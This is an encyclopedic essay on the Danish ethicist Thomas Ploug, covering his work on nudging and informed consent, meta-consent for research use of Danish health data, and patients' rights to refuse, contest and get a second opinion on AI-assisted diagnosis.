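# Thomas Ploug: career and work on consent, health data and patients' rights in medical AI

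## Training, posts at Aalborg and early work

Thomas Ploug is a Danish philosopher and a professor at Aalborg University. He works in applied ethics, the study of what people owe one another in actual practices, such as a hospital's use of consent forms or a bank's credit scoring. Much of his research concerns what institutions may do with information about people, and how much say those people should have. He and the medical ethicist Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, under which citizens choose in advance how researchers should ask for their health data. They later proposed a set of rights for patients whose diagnosis involves artificial intelligence (AI).

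Aalborg University's profile of Thomas Ploug lists no degrees or appointment dates, and neither the university nor his publisher states where, when or on what subject he took his doctorate. He had it by about 2009, when he announced his book *Ethics in Cyberspace* on a mailing list for internet researchers and signed as a Ph.D. in the Department of Communication at Aalborg's Copenhagen campus. In November 2009 the Faculty of Humanities named him its lecturer of the year, according to Aalborg University. He was an associate professor (*lektor* in Danish) by 2010 and professor of applied ethics by 2019.

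Others have since called him a professor of data ethics. The Grundfos Foundation, which funds the REPAI project on responsible AI that he co-leads, calls him "Professor in Data and AI Ethics", and a photo caption in *Contestable (AI)*, a short profile in the magazine EU Research, reads "Professor of data ethics". Aalborg's own profile names no subject for his professorship, so these may be descriptions more than formal titles. They do fit the change in his interests. In April 2024 the university still listed "IT-Ethics" and "Ethics on the Internet" among his keywords, but by March 2026 bioethics, data ethics and AI ethics had replaced them.

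As of March 2026, Aalborg University lists Ploug as director of the Centre for AI Ethics, Law, and Policy and the Centre for Ethics Education. He also chairs the university's research ethics committee and is a guest professor at Halmstad University in Sweden. He has sat on a clinical ethics committee at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, and was a member of the Danish Council on Ethics from 2010 to 2016. He also belonged to the expert group behind a 2018 report on AI and ethics from the SIRI Commission, a Danish commission that the engineers' association IDA helped set up.

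Ploug's interest in the logic of time is separate from his other interests. This field extends ordinary logic to statements such as "it will rain", whose truth depends on when someone makes them. Ploug also worked with Peter Øhrstrøm, a specialist in the field at Aalborg, on HANDS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2008 to 2011 to help teenagers with autism develop socially.

### *Ethics in Cyberspace*

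In *Ethics in Cyberspace*, Ploug (2009) set out to explain why people seem to treat one another differently online than face to face. He calls this observation his "basic premise", gives a chapter to correcting its shortcomings, and spends most of the rest of the book explaining it.

That explanation depends on belief. People act for reasons, and one thing that keeps a person from hurting another is the conviction that the other is real. If communicating through a computer weakens that conviction, it may also change what people are willing to do to each other. The book's central question is therefore what makes anyone believe that another person is real, which sounds more like a question of epistemology than of ethics.

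Ploug offers three hypotheses. The first connects the belief with determinateness, which roughly means having definite features of one's own. The second connects it with causality and the "life-world", the everyday surroundings in which people and things act on one another. The third connects it with vulnerability, the other's capacity to be harmed. He then asks what evidence of these people get online. Someone sitting across a table can see the other person's face, a coat wet from the same rain, or a flinch at an unkind word, while someone in a text-only chat room sees just a name and some typed lines.

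In the opening chapter, also titled *Ethics in cyberspace* (2009), Ploug applies his account to ordinary chat rooms, virtual worlds such as Second Life (where users move about as animated figures) and, to a lesser degree, remotely operated robots. He thinks it may also explain part of how distance in space or time affects conduct in general.

Ploug claims that the setting *may* have this effect, and his caution is appropriate because the claim is partly psychological and his method is conceptual analysis. Anonymity, or the small chance of facing consequences, could produce the same behaviour in someone who never doubts that there is a person on the other end. People can also be vicious online to former friends, whose reality they have little reason to doubt. Ploug discusses alternative explanations in his closing chapter, but experiments that vary the evidence that the other person is real,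 while holding anonymity fixed, would help to choose between them.

Brad Reid reviewed the book for *ACM Computing Reviews* in October 2009. He thought it best suited to a graduate seminar and called it "a valuable first step" for anyone who suspects that ethics needs face-to-face contact. In March 2010, Erich von Dietze wrote in *Metapsychology Online Reviews* that the subject was timely and important, and that Ploug's interest lay in ethical theory. Both judgements come from extracts the publisher chose to promote the book, so they are probably favourable selections.

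### Søren Holm and informed consent

Søren Holm, then editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, was one of the book's endorsers and called it "a very significant contribution to the literature of applied ethics". Holm is a physician and philosopher, and a former member of the Danish Council on Ethics. His Norwegian publisher, Cappelen Damm, lists him on its author page as professor of bioethics at the University of Manchester, with a second professorship in medical ethics at the University of Oslo.

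Holm therefore knew Ploug's work by 2009, and the two were publishing together by 2012 and have continued to collaborate. In *AI in medicine*, his slides for a 2024 talk, Holm wrote, "Most of my thinking and research about AI is done in collaboration with" Ploug. Underneath, he listed five papers that they had co-written, four of them with Ploug as first author.

Their common starting point is informed consent, meaning permission from a person who knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. In medical research, the idea goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964, which *Pathology and Biobanking* cites as its basis. Both were written in response to the abuse of human subjects. Informed consent also applies to ordinary medical treatment. The philosopher Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, gives the standard conditions.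 The patient must be competent to decide, have the relevant information, and decide voluntarily, sufficiently free from outside control. If any of these conditions is missing, the consent is invalid even if the patient has signed a form, and a surgeon who goes ahead wrongs the patient and may be committing battery.

The rule is based on the value of autonomy, which Holm describes as the freedom to choose among the options one has. Such choices let people pursue a plan of life, and overriding them fails to respect people as competent choosers. Because people cannot choose well among options they have not heard of, health professionals are responsible for informing patients and making sure they have understood.

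### Nudging in the clinic

A patient can have all the facts and still decide under an influence that they do not notice. Fewer people will agree to an operation if they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure than if they hear that it has a 90% chance of success, though the two statements are logically equivalent. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the deliberate use of such effects "nudging". A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that predictably steers people towards one option while leaving the others open. Thaler and Sunstein called the underlying policy libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because the planner decides what is good for people, and libertarian because people can still choose differently.

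In 2012, Ploug, Holm and a colleague tested the idea on Denmark's national breast-screening programme. As *Preconceptions influence women's perceptions of information on breast cancer screening* describes it, the regional health service writes to women aged 50 to 69 and offers them a mammogram every second year. The letter comes with a leaflet and a pre-booked appointment. A woman's options are intact because she can ignore the appointment, but attending has become the default, so declining requires a decision.

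Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge must leave people better off. Ploug and his colleagues concluded that the influence on Danish women fails that test for several reasons. They recommended a "liberty-enhancing" approach, which would aim to increase women's freedom to choose instead of steering them for their own good. The benefit of screening is open to dispute because it finds some cancers early but also leads to overdiagnosis, the detection and treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. In *Nudging in Screening*, a review of 109 publications, Hofmann and Stanak (2018) name breast cancer among the conditions where the argument over outcomes has been most heated.

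The women interviewed for *Preconceptions influence women's perceptions* did not know that overdiagnosis was a possible harm of the mammogram, which supports the worry about consent. But their decisions had depended mainly on what their friends and family thought and less on the leaflet, and they actively disregarded information that conflicted with the view they already held. If that is typical, the pre-booked time may steer women less than its critics suppose, and a more candid leaflet may do little to make their choices freer.

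The argument then moved from screening to the consulting room. Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, conceded that a nudge can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses but defended nudging in a wide range of other conditions. He thought it could even ease an old conflict in medical ethics, between doing what is good for patients and respecting what they decide, because the doctor secures the good outcome while the patient still chooses. Holm and Ploug replied in the same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics* that nudging fails in the clinical context. Ploug and Holm (2013), in *Pharmaceutical “Nudging”*, extended the notion to evaluative conditioning, a technique used in advertising that makes people like a thing more by repeatedly pairing it with something pleasant.

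Ploug and Holm gave their fullest statement two years later, in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context* (2015). They sorted recent work into three positions on how nudging relates to informed consent and argued that all three protect the patient's autonomy too weakly. They granted that nudging may be beneficial and did not want to abolish it. They proposed a fourth position, in which nudging and informed consent are each valuable in a different domain of interaction, and their argument implies that the clinic is a domain for informed consent.

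Nudging may conflict with informed consent even when the patient keeps every option. Consent is supposed to show what the patient judges best after taking in the facts, but a nudge works through biases and mental shortcuts, so the patient's agreement may reflect only those. Kiener counts Ploug and Holm among the sceptics who think that nudging will often subvert a person's decision-making, and among those who hold that an acceptable nudge must neither disrupt someone's reasoning nor exploit an existing flaw in it.

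Framing is the hard case because a doctor has to present the numbers in some form. The philosopher William Simkulet had argued that framing is rational persuasion rather than nudging because it can improve a patient's grasp of the risks, and that proper disclosure may even require it. Ploug (2018), in *Physicians’ framing and recommendations. Are they nudging?*, disagreed, citing evidence that patients favour a risky intervention more when they hear the chance of survival than when they hear the risk of death. Both versions contain the same facts, so the facts can't explain the difference. A doctor who picks the survival figure to get agreement is therefore changing behaviour by non-rational means, which is how Simkulet himself defined nudging. Ploug concluded only that framing may be nudging and may breach informed consent. His argument would not seem to apply to a doctor who gives both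 figures.

Kiener describes a case that seriously challenges this line of thought. In the part taken from a true story, a woman with early cervical cancer refuses surgery because she feels well and because, out of racial prejudice, she distrusts her black physician. Kiener then supposes that the physician sends in a nurse, a white man from the woman's religious community whom she trusts blindly, to tell her only that she should take the medical evidence seriously. She does, sees that she was mistaken, and agrees to the operation because of the evidence. Her consent looks valid, even though the influence was hidden, she could not have resisted it, and it exploited an irrational bias. One can reply that the nurse nudged her only to consider the evidence, not to consent. Kiener answers that such nudges can also invalidate consent, for instance when a doctor makes some of the evidence vivid and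 the rest easy to overlook.

Ploug concludes that a nudge undermines consent if and only if the person doing the nudging cannot justify it to the patient. This test is more discriminating than a ban on all nudges in the clinic, but it is harder to apply. The doctor must judge whether the patient would accept the justification, and the doctor already wants a particular answer, which gives some reason to prefer a ban.

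Defenders of nudging also argue that it is unavoidable. Every invitation to screening has some wording and some default, as Hofmann and Stanak note, so health services may as well choose them deliberately. Some influence is indeed unavoidable, but that does not mean the service must choose the version that fills the most appointments. Hofmann and Stanak report figures suggesting that a focus on attendance can leave people poorly informed. Germany and England nudged women towards breast screening and reached attendance of 50% and 70%, but only 2 to 4% of women there understood the benefit. In Russia, without nudging, fewer women came and 18% understood it. The three countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. Hofmann and Stanak accept nudging where good evidence shows that benefits far exceed harms, and they want it to make people "better choosers" as well as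 more frequent attenders.

Zameska (2024) has since challenged that last hope, which comes close to the liberty-enhancing approach. In *Why we should not “help bad choosers”*, Zameska argues that screening has other people's values built into it before any patient decides. In prostate screening, for example, someone has to set the level of a blood protein at which a man goes on to a biopsy. A low threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy men for needless biopsies, and no measurement can settle whether missed cancers or needless biopsies are worse. A nudge towards the test therefore brings someone else's judgement about those errors into the man's choice, even when its designers mean only to help him follow his own.

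## The Council on Ethics and consent to the use of health data

In 2011 Ploug also began to work on consent as a public adviser. The Danish Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) advises on biotechnology that affects people, nature and food, and on ethical questions in the health service, and tries to start public debate about them. According to a membership list from the health ministry, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd* (2010), a parliamentary committee picks nine of the 17 members, the health minister four, and the ministers for the environment, food, science and business one each. The members at the time included academics, a farmer, a vet and the head of the midwives' association.

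Ploug was one of the nine members the parliamentary committee appointed to the Council. The list dates his first term from 1 January 2011 to the end of 2013, so the 2010 on his university profile is probably the year the committee chose him. Members serve three-year terms and can be reappointed once. In October 2013, Elmose (2013) reminded the committee that it could reappoint Ploug, and it evidently did, because he was chairing one of the Council's working groups in 2015. In Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse (2014), the health minister named five of the nine appointees as having terms with other dates and gave 31 December 2016 as the end date for the other four. Ploug was one of those four, so his two terms add up to the maximum of six years.

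### Research without asking

Danish researchers have unusually good health data and biological samples to work with. The health service keeps registers of diagnoses, prescriptions and causes of death, as well as biobanks, which are stores of blood and tissue. Ploug (2015) pointed out in slides for a talk, *The Danish Debate on Research using Health Data and Biological Material*, that every Dane has a personal number, so researchers can link one person's entries across all of these sources. The Council's statement *Forskning i sundhedsdata og biologisk materiale i Danmark* (Det Etiske Råd, 2015) reports that the national pathology bank held about 14 million tissue samples and that another biobank had kept heel-prick blood from every newborn since 1982.

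The Statens Serum Institut, the state institute for infectious diseases, holds much of this data. In 2014 it released data for research and statistics at least 400 times, and a single release could cover several hundred thousand people. Within a year it passed on information about nearly everyone in the country, usually without their consent and, the Council suspected, without most of them knowing. Research using such data has real benefits. For example, a study based on the Danish registers helped to refute the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

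Danish law has required informed consent for health research since 1992, but parliament has added exceptions. Since 2003, research on register data has typically needed no consent. Since 2004, research ethics committees have been able to waive consent for biobank research, and by 2015 they usually did. Patients do not agree to being in the registers, because hospitals and doctors are legally required to report data to them, according to Det Etiske Råd's *Sundhedsdata juridiske aspekter* (2015). A patient who objected could sign up to the Tissue Use Register to keep samples taken during treatment out of all research, but that register did not cover data.

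### How meta-consent works

Specific consent covers one named project. People can find out what they are agreeing to, but researchers must contact them again whenever the project changes unexpectedly, and many never reply. Broad consent covers many future projects, perhaps all cancer research. It means less work for researchers and participants, but the Council doubted that it counts as informed, because nobody can predict how the research will develop. Under presumed consent, researchers use people's data without asking, unless they have opted out. The Council noted that some critics think "missing consent and compulsory participation" would be a more accurate name.

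Ploug and Holm's meta-consent lets people choose among such arrangements. In the version the Council considered, the state would ask each citizen to choose, for instance at the age of 18, through a website or digital mailbox that Danes already use. For each main kind of material (medical records, registers, and blood and tissue), the citizen would choose to give broad consent, to hear about every project separately, or to refuse. The system would store these choices, and the citizen could change them at any time. Researchers would need to contact only the people who had asked to hear about each project.

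Suppose a young woman gives broad consent for the use of her register data but wants to be asked each time about her tissue. A team comparing prescriptions with hospital admissions to look for side effects can include her without contacting her. A team that wants to sequence DNA from blood left over from a hospital test has to ask her, and she might accept a study of diabetes but refuse one of intelligence. Under the existing rules, if an ethics committee had waived consent, she could have kept her blood out of the intelligence study only by barring researchers from all her stored hospital samples. She would have had no comparable way to keep her register data out of research.

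The proposal suits a population that disagrees about consent. In a European survey that the Council cited, 41% of Danes were ready to give broad consent to biobank research, the second-highest share in Europe, while 51% preferred specific consent. Applying either rule to everyone would go against many people's wishes. The Council also saw meta-consent as an incentive for researchers to earn people's trust, since those who did would get more broad consents and have fewer requests to send.

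### The 2015 statement

Ploug chaired the six-member working group that drafted the statement, and Holm was among the outside experts thanked in it. All members of the Council thought that informed consent alone was too weak a protection for citizens or for research. They wanted fewer people to have access to individual data, more systematic supervision by the Danish Data Protection Agency, and a way for citizens to see which projects used their data. But the Council split 12 to 5 on consent itself.

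The twelve, including Ploug, backed meta-consent, partly because the risks had changed. Research on stored samples cannot physically injure people, but it can compromise their privacy. In 2012 a researcher used only information on the internet to correctly guess the identities of 50 people who had donated their genetic data anonymously. In 2014 the broadcaster DR revealed that one Danish region had for years unlawfully collected diagnoses from general practitioners all over the country. People may also not want their blood used in research they find wrong. In response to the fear that too many people would refuse, the twelve saw no reason to doubt Danes' support for research.

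The other five were Gorm Greisen, Kirsten Halsnæs, Karen Stæhr, Lillian Bondo and the Council's chair, Jacob Birkler. They thought consent serves people's interests badly because many are not interested in what a research project involves or find it hard to understand. In their view, research should depend on trust, which researchers should earn through ethical review and up-to-date data security. They wanted to keep the existing consent rules.

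This is a better argument against specific consent than against meta-consent, because under meta-consent people who find the requests tiresome could give broad consent and stop receiving them. It still has some force against meta-consent, because someone who does not know what a biobank does is poorly placed to choose how to be asked about one.

Five of the twelve, including Ploug, would let researchers include people who never answer, unless an ethics committee judged that the project would burden them significantly. This is presumed consent, which is in slight tension with Ploug's work on breast screening, where he had objected to a default that women had to act to escape. He could reply that citizens have at least been explicitly offered a choice. But if most people ignore the offer, the default applies to most of the population, and the system is in practice close to the opt-out it was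 supposed to improve on.

Danish law did not follow the majority. In April 2024 the member of parliament Kirsten Normann Andersen asked whether citizens should have an easy way to decide which kinds of research, and which researchers, could use their data, an idea close to meta-consent. The health minister, Løhde (2024), answered by restating the rules. Data protection law generally did not require consent for studies of significant importance to society, even if they used tissue from a biobank. Ethics committees could still waive consent to biobank research if it posed no health risk or other burden. If a project mapped much of people's genomes, a committee could require the researchers to tell those people about the project and how to opt out.

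Løhde also pointed to a law of December 2023, known as L 45, as a step towards more information and self-determination. The bill, as printed by Folketinget (the Danish parliament), also set conditions for "hypothesis-generating" projects, which search data for patterns without a specific hypothesis to test. During the consultation, DSAM, the Danish college of general practitioners, wrote that unless the bill protected citizens' rights better, the state should tell everyone that their data might end up in projects involving AI and profiling and that parliament had chosen not to guarantee them a right to refuse.

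### Trying it out, and the critics

Meta-consent depends on people being able and willing to state their preferences. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) tried collecting these preferences from Danes through a smartphone app. It let people say whether researchers should have access to their health data under specific consent, broad consent or other conditions. Ploug and Holm rightly described the study as a proof of concept. Such an app can help answer the complaint that asking a whole population is impractical, but a trial with research participants cannot show how many citizens would respond to a request from the state, or how well they would understand it.

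*Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data* reports on eight focus groups across Quebec, Canada, whose participants supported meta-consent as a credible alternative to existing models. They thought it would need good information, the involvement of health professionals, and default settings that society finds acceptable. The last condition matters because Ploug's own side of the Council had divided over the default. Focus groups can bring out such concerns, but they are too small to measure how widespread support is.

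The philosopher Neil Manson criticized the proposal in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. He argued that broad consent is already morally acceptable and that meta-consent brings extra costs. Ploug and Holm replied in the same journal that he had counted the costs incompletely and had defended broad consent with an analogy that misdescribes how biobank research works. They also thought that meta-consent does more to enable autonomous choice. Manson was not persuaded. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people have a claim to choose how researchers ask them for consent, or only a preference. If it is only a preference, a biobank that offers everyone a decent broad consent does not wrong them, even if many would have liked something else.

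*Dynamic consent*, a 2024 paper, raises a different objection. If meta-consent is meant to overcome the faults of broad consent, it seems odd to keep broad consent as an option. The strength of this objection depends on what the fault is. If the problem is that institutions impose broad consent on people who want more say, making it optional solves it. But if the problem is that broad consent is uninformed, choosing it freely doesn't make it informed. The Council had said that broad consent can hardly count as informed and had conceded that meta-consent shares some of its drawbacks, so the objection seems to hold. Ploug and Holm's best answer may be that a person can reasonably choose to trust researchers without knowing the details.

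Others doubt that more choice is worth having. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* discusses meta-consent together with dynamic consent, in which participants adjust their permissions over time through an online system. It traces the appeal of dynamic consent to an unstated assumption that a system is ethically better if it gives participants more choice and control. The Council's minority would have agreed that this assumption needs an argument. Mickey Gjerris, a member of the majority, voted for meta-consent in 2015 but in 2019 co-wrote *Broad consent for biobanks is best – provided it is also deep* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019). Judging by the title, they did not think a signature alone was enough.

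### The case for asking about health records

Some ethicists think that researchers should not have to ask for consent at all. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, discuss electronic health records in terms of a duty of easy rescue. The standard illustration is a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom you must save if you can do so and would only get your clothes wet. Letting researchers read your medical record looks similar, because it is a very small burden and may help to save someone's life.

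*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) replies to this argument and to two others. Ploug considers several versions of the duty of easy rescue and argues that none of them yields a *perfect* duty to take part in health record research, meaning a duty that a person must fulfil whenever the occasion arises. An imperfect duty, like the duty to give to charity, leaves some choice about when and how to fulfil it. If helping research is an imperfect duty, a person can fulfil it by joining some studies and declining others, so someone has to ask them which studies they want to join.

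The argument from "no harm" holds that reading old records hurts nobody. Ploug's account of harm includes leaks of private information, but also stigma, loss of trust, damage to solidarity and equality in health, and medicalisation (treating an ordinary part of life as a medical problem). In *Informed consent and registry-based research*, an earlier paper on a Danish circumcision registry, he and Holm argued that research on religious circumcision could stigmatise a minority and put unacceptable social pressure on it, even if the health service had recorded the information routinely for other reasons.

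I find the harms plausible, but I am less convinced that individual consent would prevent them. If a study makes a religious minority look bad, the result affects members who refused to take part as much as those who agreed. Consent protects them only if so many people refuse that the study cannot go ahead or becomes useless. An ethics committee would protect them better by rejecting the project. There is also little evidence so far of harm to individuals. The Council, whose working group Ploug chaired, knew of no case in which a loss of health data from Danish research had directly harmed anyone, despite thousands of analyses and transfers every day.

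The remaining argument is about consent bias. People who answer a request may differ from those who do not. If the sickest patients rarely reply, for example, a study will make their disease look milder than it is. The Council accepted that this happens, but noted that some studies with low response rates had produced accurate results. It asked whether some people's failure to respond justified taking the choice away from everybody. Ploug was prepared to include the non-responders, which would remove much of the bias but would mean no longer requiring their consent.

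### The blood samples

Ploug had begun to worry about the Statens Serum Institut's collection soon after the institute opened the Danish National Biobank in 2012. "A health registry of this size will definitely threaten Danes' privacy," he told the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Doctors warn of health data abuse* (2013). The Copenhagen Post later reported in *Science round up SSI caught up in blood bank scandal* (2020) that the institute had passed samples to researchers for over six years without the permission it needed from the Data Protection Agency.

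The 2024 case was about what the institute had told patients. When doctors send in samples to be tested for bacteria or viruses, some material is often left over, and the institute had been freezing it in the biobank without informing the patients. In February 2023, the Data Protection Agency ruled on the institute's duty to inform them, but the case became a national story only on 14 April 2024, when DR reported that the state had been freezing people's blood samples for years without notice. The storage itself had a legal basis that did not depend on consent, as Løhde explained to parliament.

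The next day a story headed "Expert on blood sample case: Deeply problematic" began to spread, and Aalborg University counts 18 pieces of coverage featuring Ploug and Kent Kristensen, of the University of Southern Denmark. On 22 April, after what the press called a new blood sample case at the institute, another headline described a professor as "furious" and quoted him as saying "They are gambling with our trust". Ploug had already argued in his 2015 slides that trust is a precondition for patients to share information, and therefore for adequate treatment, and had asked for openness about who uses health data and for what.

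Secrecy also undermines the opt-out. The Tissue Use Register is the main protection Danish law offers people who object to research on their samples, and the biobank checks it before releasing any, according to a ministerial answer published by Folketinget. But people can hardly opt out of research on samples they do not know exist. In 2015 the Council recommended that the authorities find out how many Danes knew about the opt-out and make it better known. In 2024 Løhde agreed that it could not be assumed that all citizens had heard of it.

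The institute responded by writing to everyone affected, which it expected to be about 3 million people, roughly half the population. In the letters, it tells people that it holds a sample from them, explains the Tissue Use Register, and describes how to have the sample destroyed. The mailing was under way by the end of the year, according to Statens Serum Institut's *Årsrapport 2024*. In an answer printed by Folketinget, however, Statistics Denmark, which also holds health registers, told parliament that it had reviewed its own reliance on an exemption from the duty to inform and saw no reason to change it.

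By August 2025 Denmark had another controversy, over the use of newborn screening samples for broad research purposes. The Amsterdam research group Law for Health and Life reports in *Mahsa Shabani in Science about the re-use of newborn screening samples* (2025) that its member Shabani urged extreme caution with such secondary use, because public screening programmes depend on trust.

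## What patients may demand when AI helps to diagnose them

The debates about consent concern what happens to patients' data after treatment, but in 2020 Ploug and Holm turned to the treatment itself. Over the next few years they argued that patients should be able to refuse an AI diagnosis, contest it, and get a second opinion on it. In his 2024 slides, Holm also listed a more basic right to know that AI was involved and how.

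### The right to refuse

In their first article on the subject, from 2020, Ploug and Holm defend a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. One ground is the physician's role in helping patients work out what they want. A singer with throat cancer might accept a lower chance of survival to keep her voice, but Holm points out that AI advice usually assumes a fixed ranking of such interests. Ploug and Holm also cite bias and the opacity of many of these systems, which are black boxes because people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Finally, they argue that patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society, even if it would serve them well personally.

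As Ploug and Holm (2023) restate the right in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, patients may insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis or plan the treatment, but they may not insist on care without any equipment that contains AI. By then they thought the best justification for the right was that it protects the patient as a citizen. On this view, a patient who fears that hospitals are becoming too dependent on machines may act on that fear in the clinic, provided that the fear is rational and the patient can defend it with reasons other citizens could accept.

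A critic in the same journal accepted the right but objected to this defence of it, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He preferred to base the right on autonomy and social pluralism, and to limit it where refusal would cause needless harm, cost too much or deprive other patients of care. That seems the better basis, since patients may already refuse an operation for bad reasons. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* confirms that patients in the UK can refuse treatment for any reason. But it finds the law less clear on whether they could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue, because professionals normally decide how to process samples.

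Some patients want such a right. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* thought that people who felt strongly should be able to opt out. The practical difficulty is providing an alternative. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that clinicians respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but does not require hospitals to always maintain a complete parallel service without AI. The deskilling that Ploug and Holm worry about would make the problem worse, because if doctors who rely on AI gradually lose their skills, patients who insist on a human diagnosis will get a poorer one.

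### What a patient needs to know to object

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system profiles them, and it lets them contest certain automated decisions. But it doesn't define "meaningful", so what a hospital must tell a patient could range from why the diagnosis is the best scientific explanation of the symptoms to merely the fact that a machine made the diagnosis from health data.

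Ploug and Holm propose that patients get enough information to contest the diagnosis effectively. They call the right to contest "empty" without this information, since saying "I disagree" does not help a patient who cannot find out what might have gone wrong. Ploug and Holm focus on what a patient needs after the diagnosis, while earlier writers on contestability had mostly asked how designers could build systems that expert users can challenge.

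Ploug and Holm think patients may want to contest four aspects of an AI-assisted diagnosis. The first is the use of their data, because records can be sensitive, outdated or wrong. The second is bias, because patients have a right to protect themselves against discrimination. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm for allocating extra care, where correcting a racial bias would have raised the share of black patients receiving that care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The third is the system's performance, because even an accurate system misdiagnoses some people. The fourth is the division of labour between doctors and AI, because a poor arrangement can make the diagnosis worse, for example when doctors defer to the AI too readily.

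These four dimensions give thirteen pieces of information. The table applies them to an imaginary woman whose mammogram an AI system has marked as suspicious. All the answers are invented.

| Dimension | What she may ask | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. What types of data about me did the system use? | Today's images, her age and her previous images |
| | 2. Where did the data come from? | The screening clinic and her hospital record |
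| Bias | 3. What data did the developers train it on? | Mammograms of women aged 50 to 69 in two countries |
| | 4. Who labelled the training data? | Radiologists, using later biopsy results |
| | 5. Has anyone tested it for bias? | Yes, by age and breast density, but not by ethnicity |
| Performance | 6. How well does it perform? | It finds 88 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 6 of 100 healthy women |
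| | 7. How did the testers establish that? | On 20,000 old mammograms with known outcomes |
| | 8. What were the key indicators in my case? | A dense area in the left breast |
| | 9. What are the alternatives, and how probable are they? | A benign growth (30%) or scar tissue (10%) |
| | 10. What would lead to a reconsideration? | An ultrasound or biopsy without signs of cancer |
| Division of labour | 11. What did the AI do? | It read the images first and marked the suspicious area |
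| | 12. What did the health professionals do? | One radiologist confirmed the finding after seeing the mark |
| | 13. Who is legally responsible? | The hospital |

The woman can now make specific objections. If she once had surgery on that breast and her record does not mention it, she can correct the data and ask whether scar tissue has become a more likely explanation. If she belongs to an ethnic minority, she can point out that nobody tested the system for ethnic bias. Ploug and Holm think a plausible general claim of bias would entitle her to an investigation of her own case, for instance by changing some input data to see whether the result changes. She can also ask for a radiologist who has not seen the AI's mark to read the images.

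Most patients will probably not want all this, and Ploug and Holm do not require doctors to recite it. They require doctors only to tell every patient when they have used AI advice. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, describes this duty as commonly accepted but argues against it. The other information has to be available if a patient contests the advice, so developers must supply it and hospitals must train staff to explain it.

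That training matters because patients may not understand the figures. In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) call the four dimensions a notable set of criteria, but object that most patients cannot understand accuracy metrics or tell how they should affect a decision. In practice, patients will depend on a doctor to interpret the answers, possibly the same doctor whose diagnosis they want to challenge.

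A later book chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021), lists fourteen requirements under the same four headings. It also sets conditions for the right itself, which must be based on moral values, protect patients effectively, be proportionate to the burdens it places on others, and follow from a more general right to contest medical decisions.

### A second opinion, perhaps from another machine

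A patient who successfully contests a diagnosis still needs a better one. Ploug and Holm therefore argue for a positive right to a second opinion, meaning that the health service must provide one, not merely allow patients to seek it. They argue that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm, that AI will inevitably harm some patients through errors and bias, and that a second opinion protects patients better than consent or refusal does. They find no compelling reason against such a right.

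Ploug and Holm think a second opinion protects patients better than consent or refusal, because neither of those corrects the AI's errors. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, and as the benefits grow, more people will give up their right to refuse. Ploug and Holm's earlier research on routinisation, where people consent out of habit to get what they want, supports that prediction. A second opinion lets patients keep the benefits while checking for errors.

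Ploug and Holm returned to this distinction in 2025 in a short comment in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, according to Aalborg University. Its title, "Consenting to and Contesting AI Use–Different Functions but Both Are Necessary", states their position. Their earlier papers describe consent as the patient's decision beforehand on whether doctors may use AI, and contesting as a way to challenge the result afterwards. For example, a woman may be happy for AI to read her mammogram but later think it made a mistake.

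Doctors also make mistakes, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why AI calls for a special right. They point out that doctors can give their reasons in conversation and adapt the explanation to a patient's situation and vulnerabilities. They expected AI to surpass doctors at diagnosis in some fields long before it could explain its diagnoses in this way. They also cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, which makes a doctor's approval a weaker check than it appears. A doctor can also reconsider a diagnosis, while a "locked" system, one that no longer changes, always gives the same output for the same input.

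The second opinion could come from a physician or from a substantially independent AI system. Patients may trust a physician more, but another AI may be cheaper and, if AI comes to outperform doctors, more accurate. Ploug and Holm suggest offering both for now, though they think the evidence may eventually favour offering only the AI. They admit they have not worked out what makes two systems independent, which is a serious gap because two systems trained on the same biased records could give the same wrong answer.

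Ploug and Holm also argue that if an AI system is likely to produce a better outcome than a process involving doctors, patients should have a right to its diagnosis even if no doctor can explain it. This seems at first to conflict with their earlier work. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and they want patients to have the complementary right to choose such decisions.

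### Regulating by risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, which include most AI for diagnosis. Their makers must use good data, manage risks and allow for human oversight. At the end of 2026, these duties do not yet apply to makers of AI medical devices. The Act as enacted gives them until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by another year.

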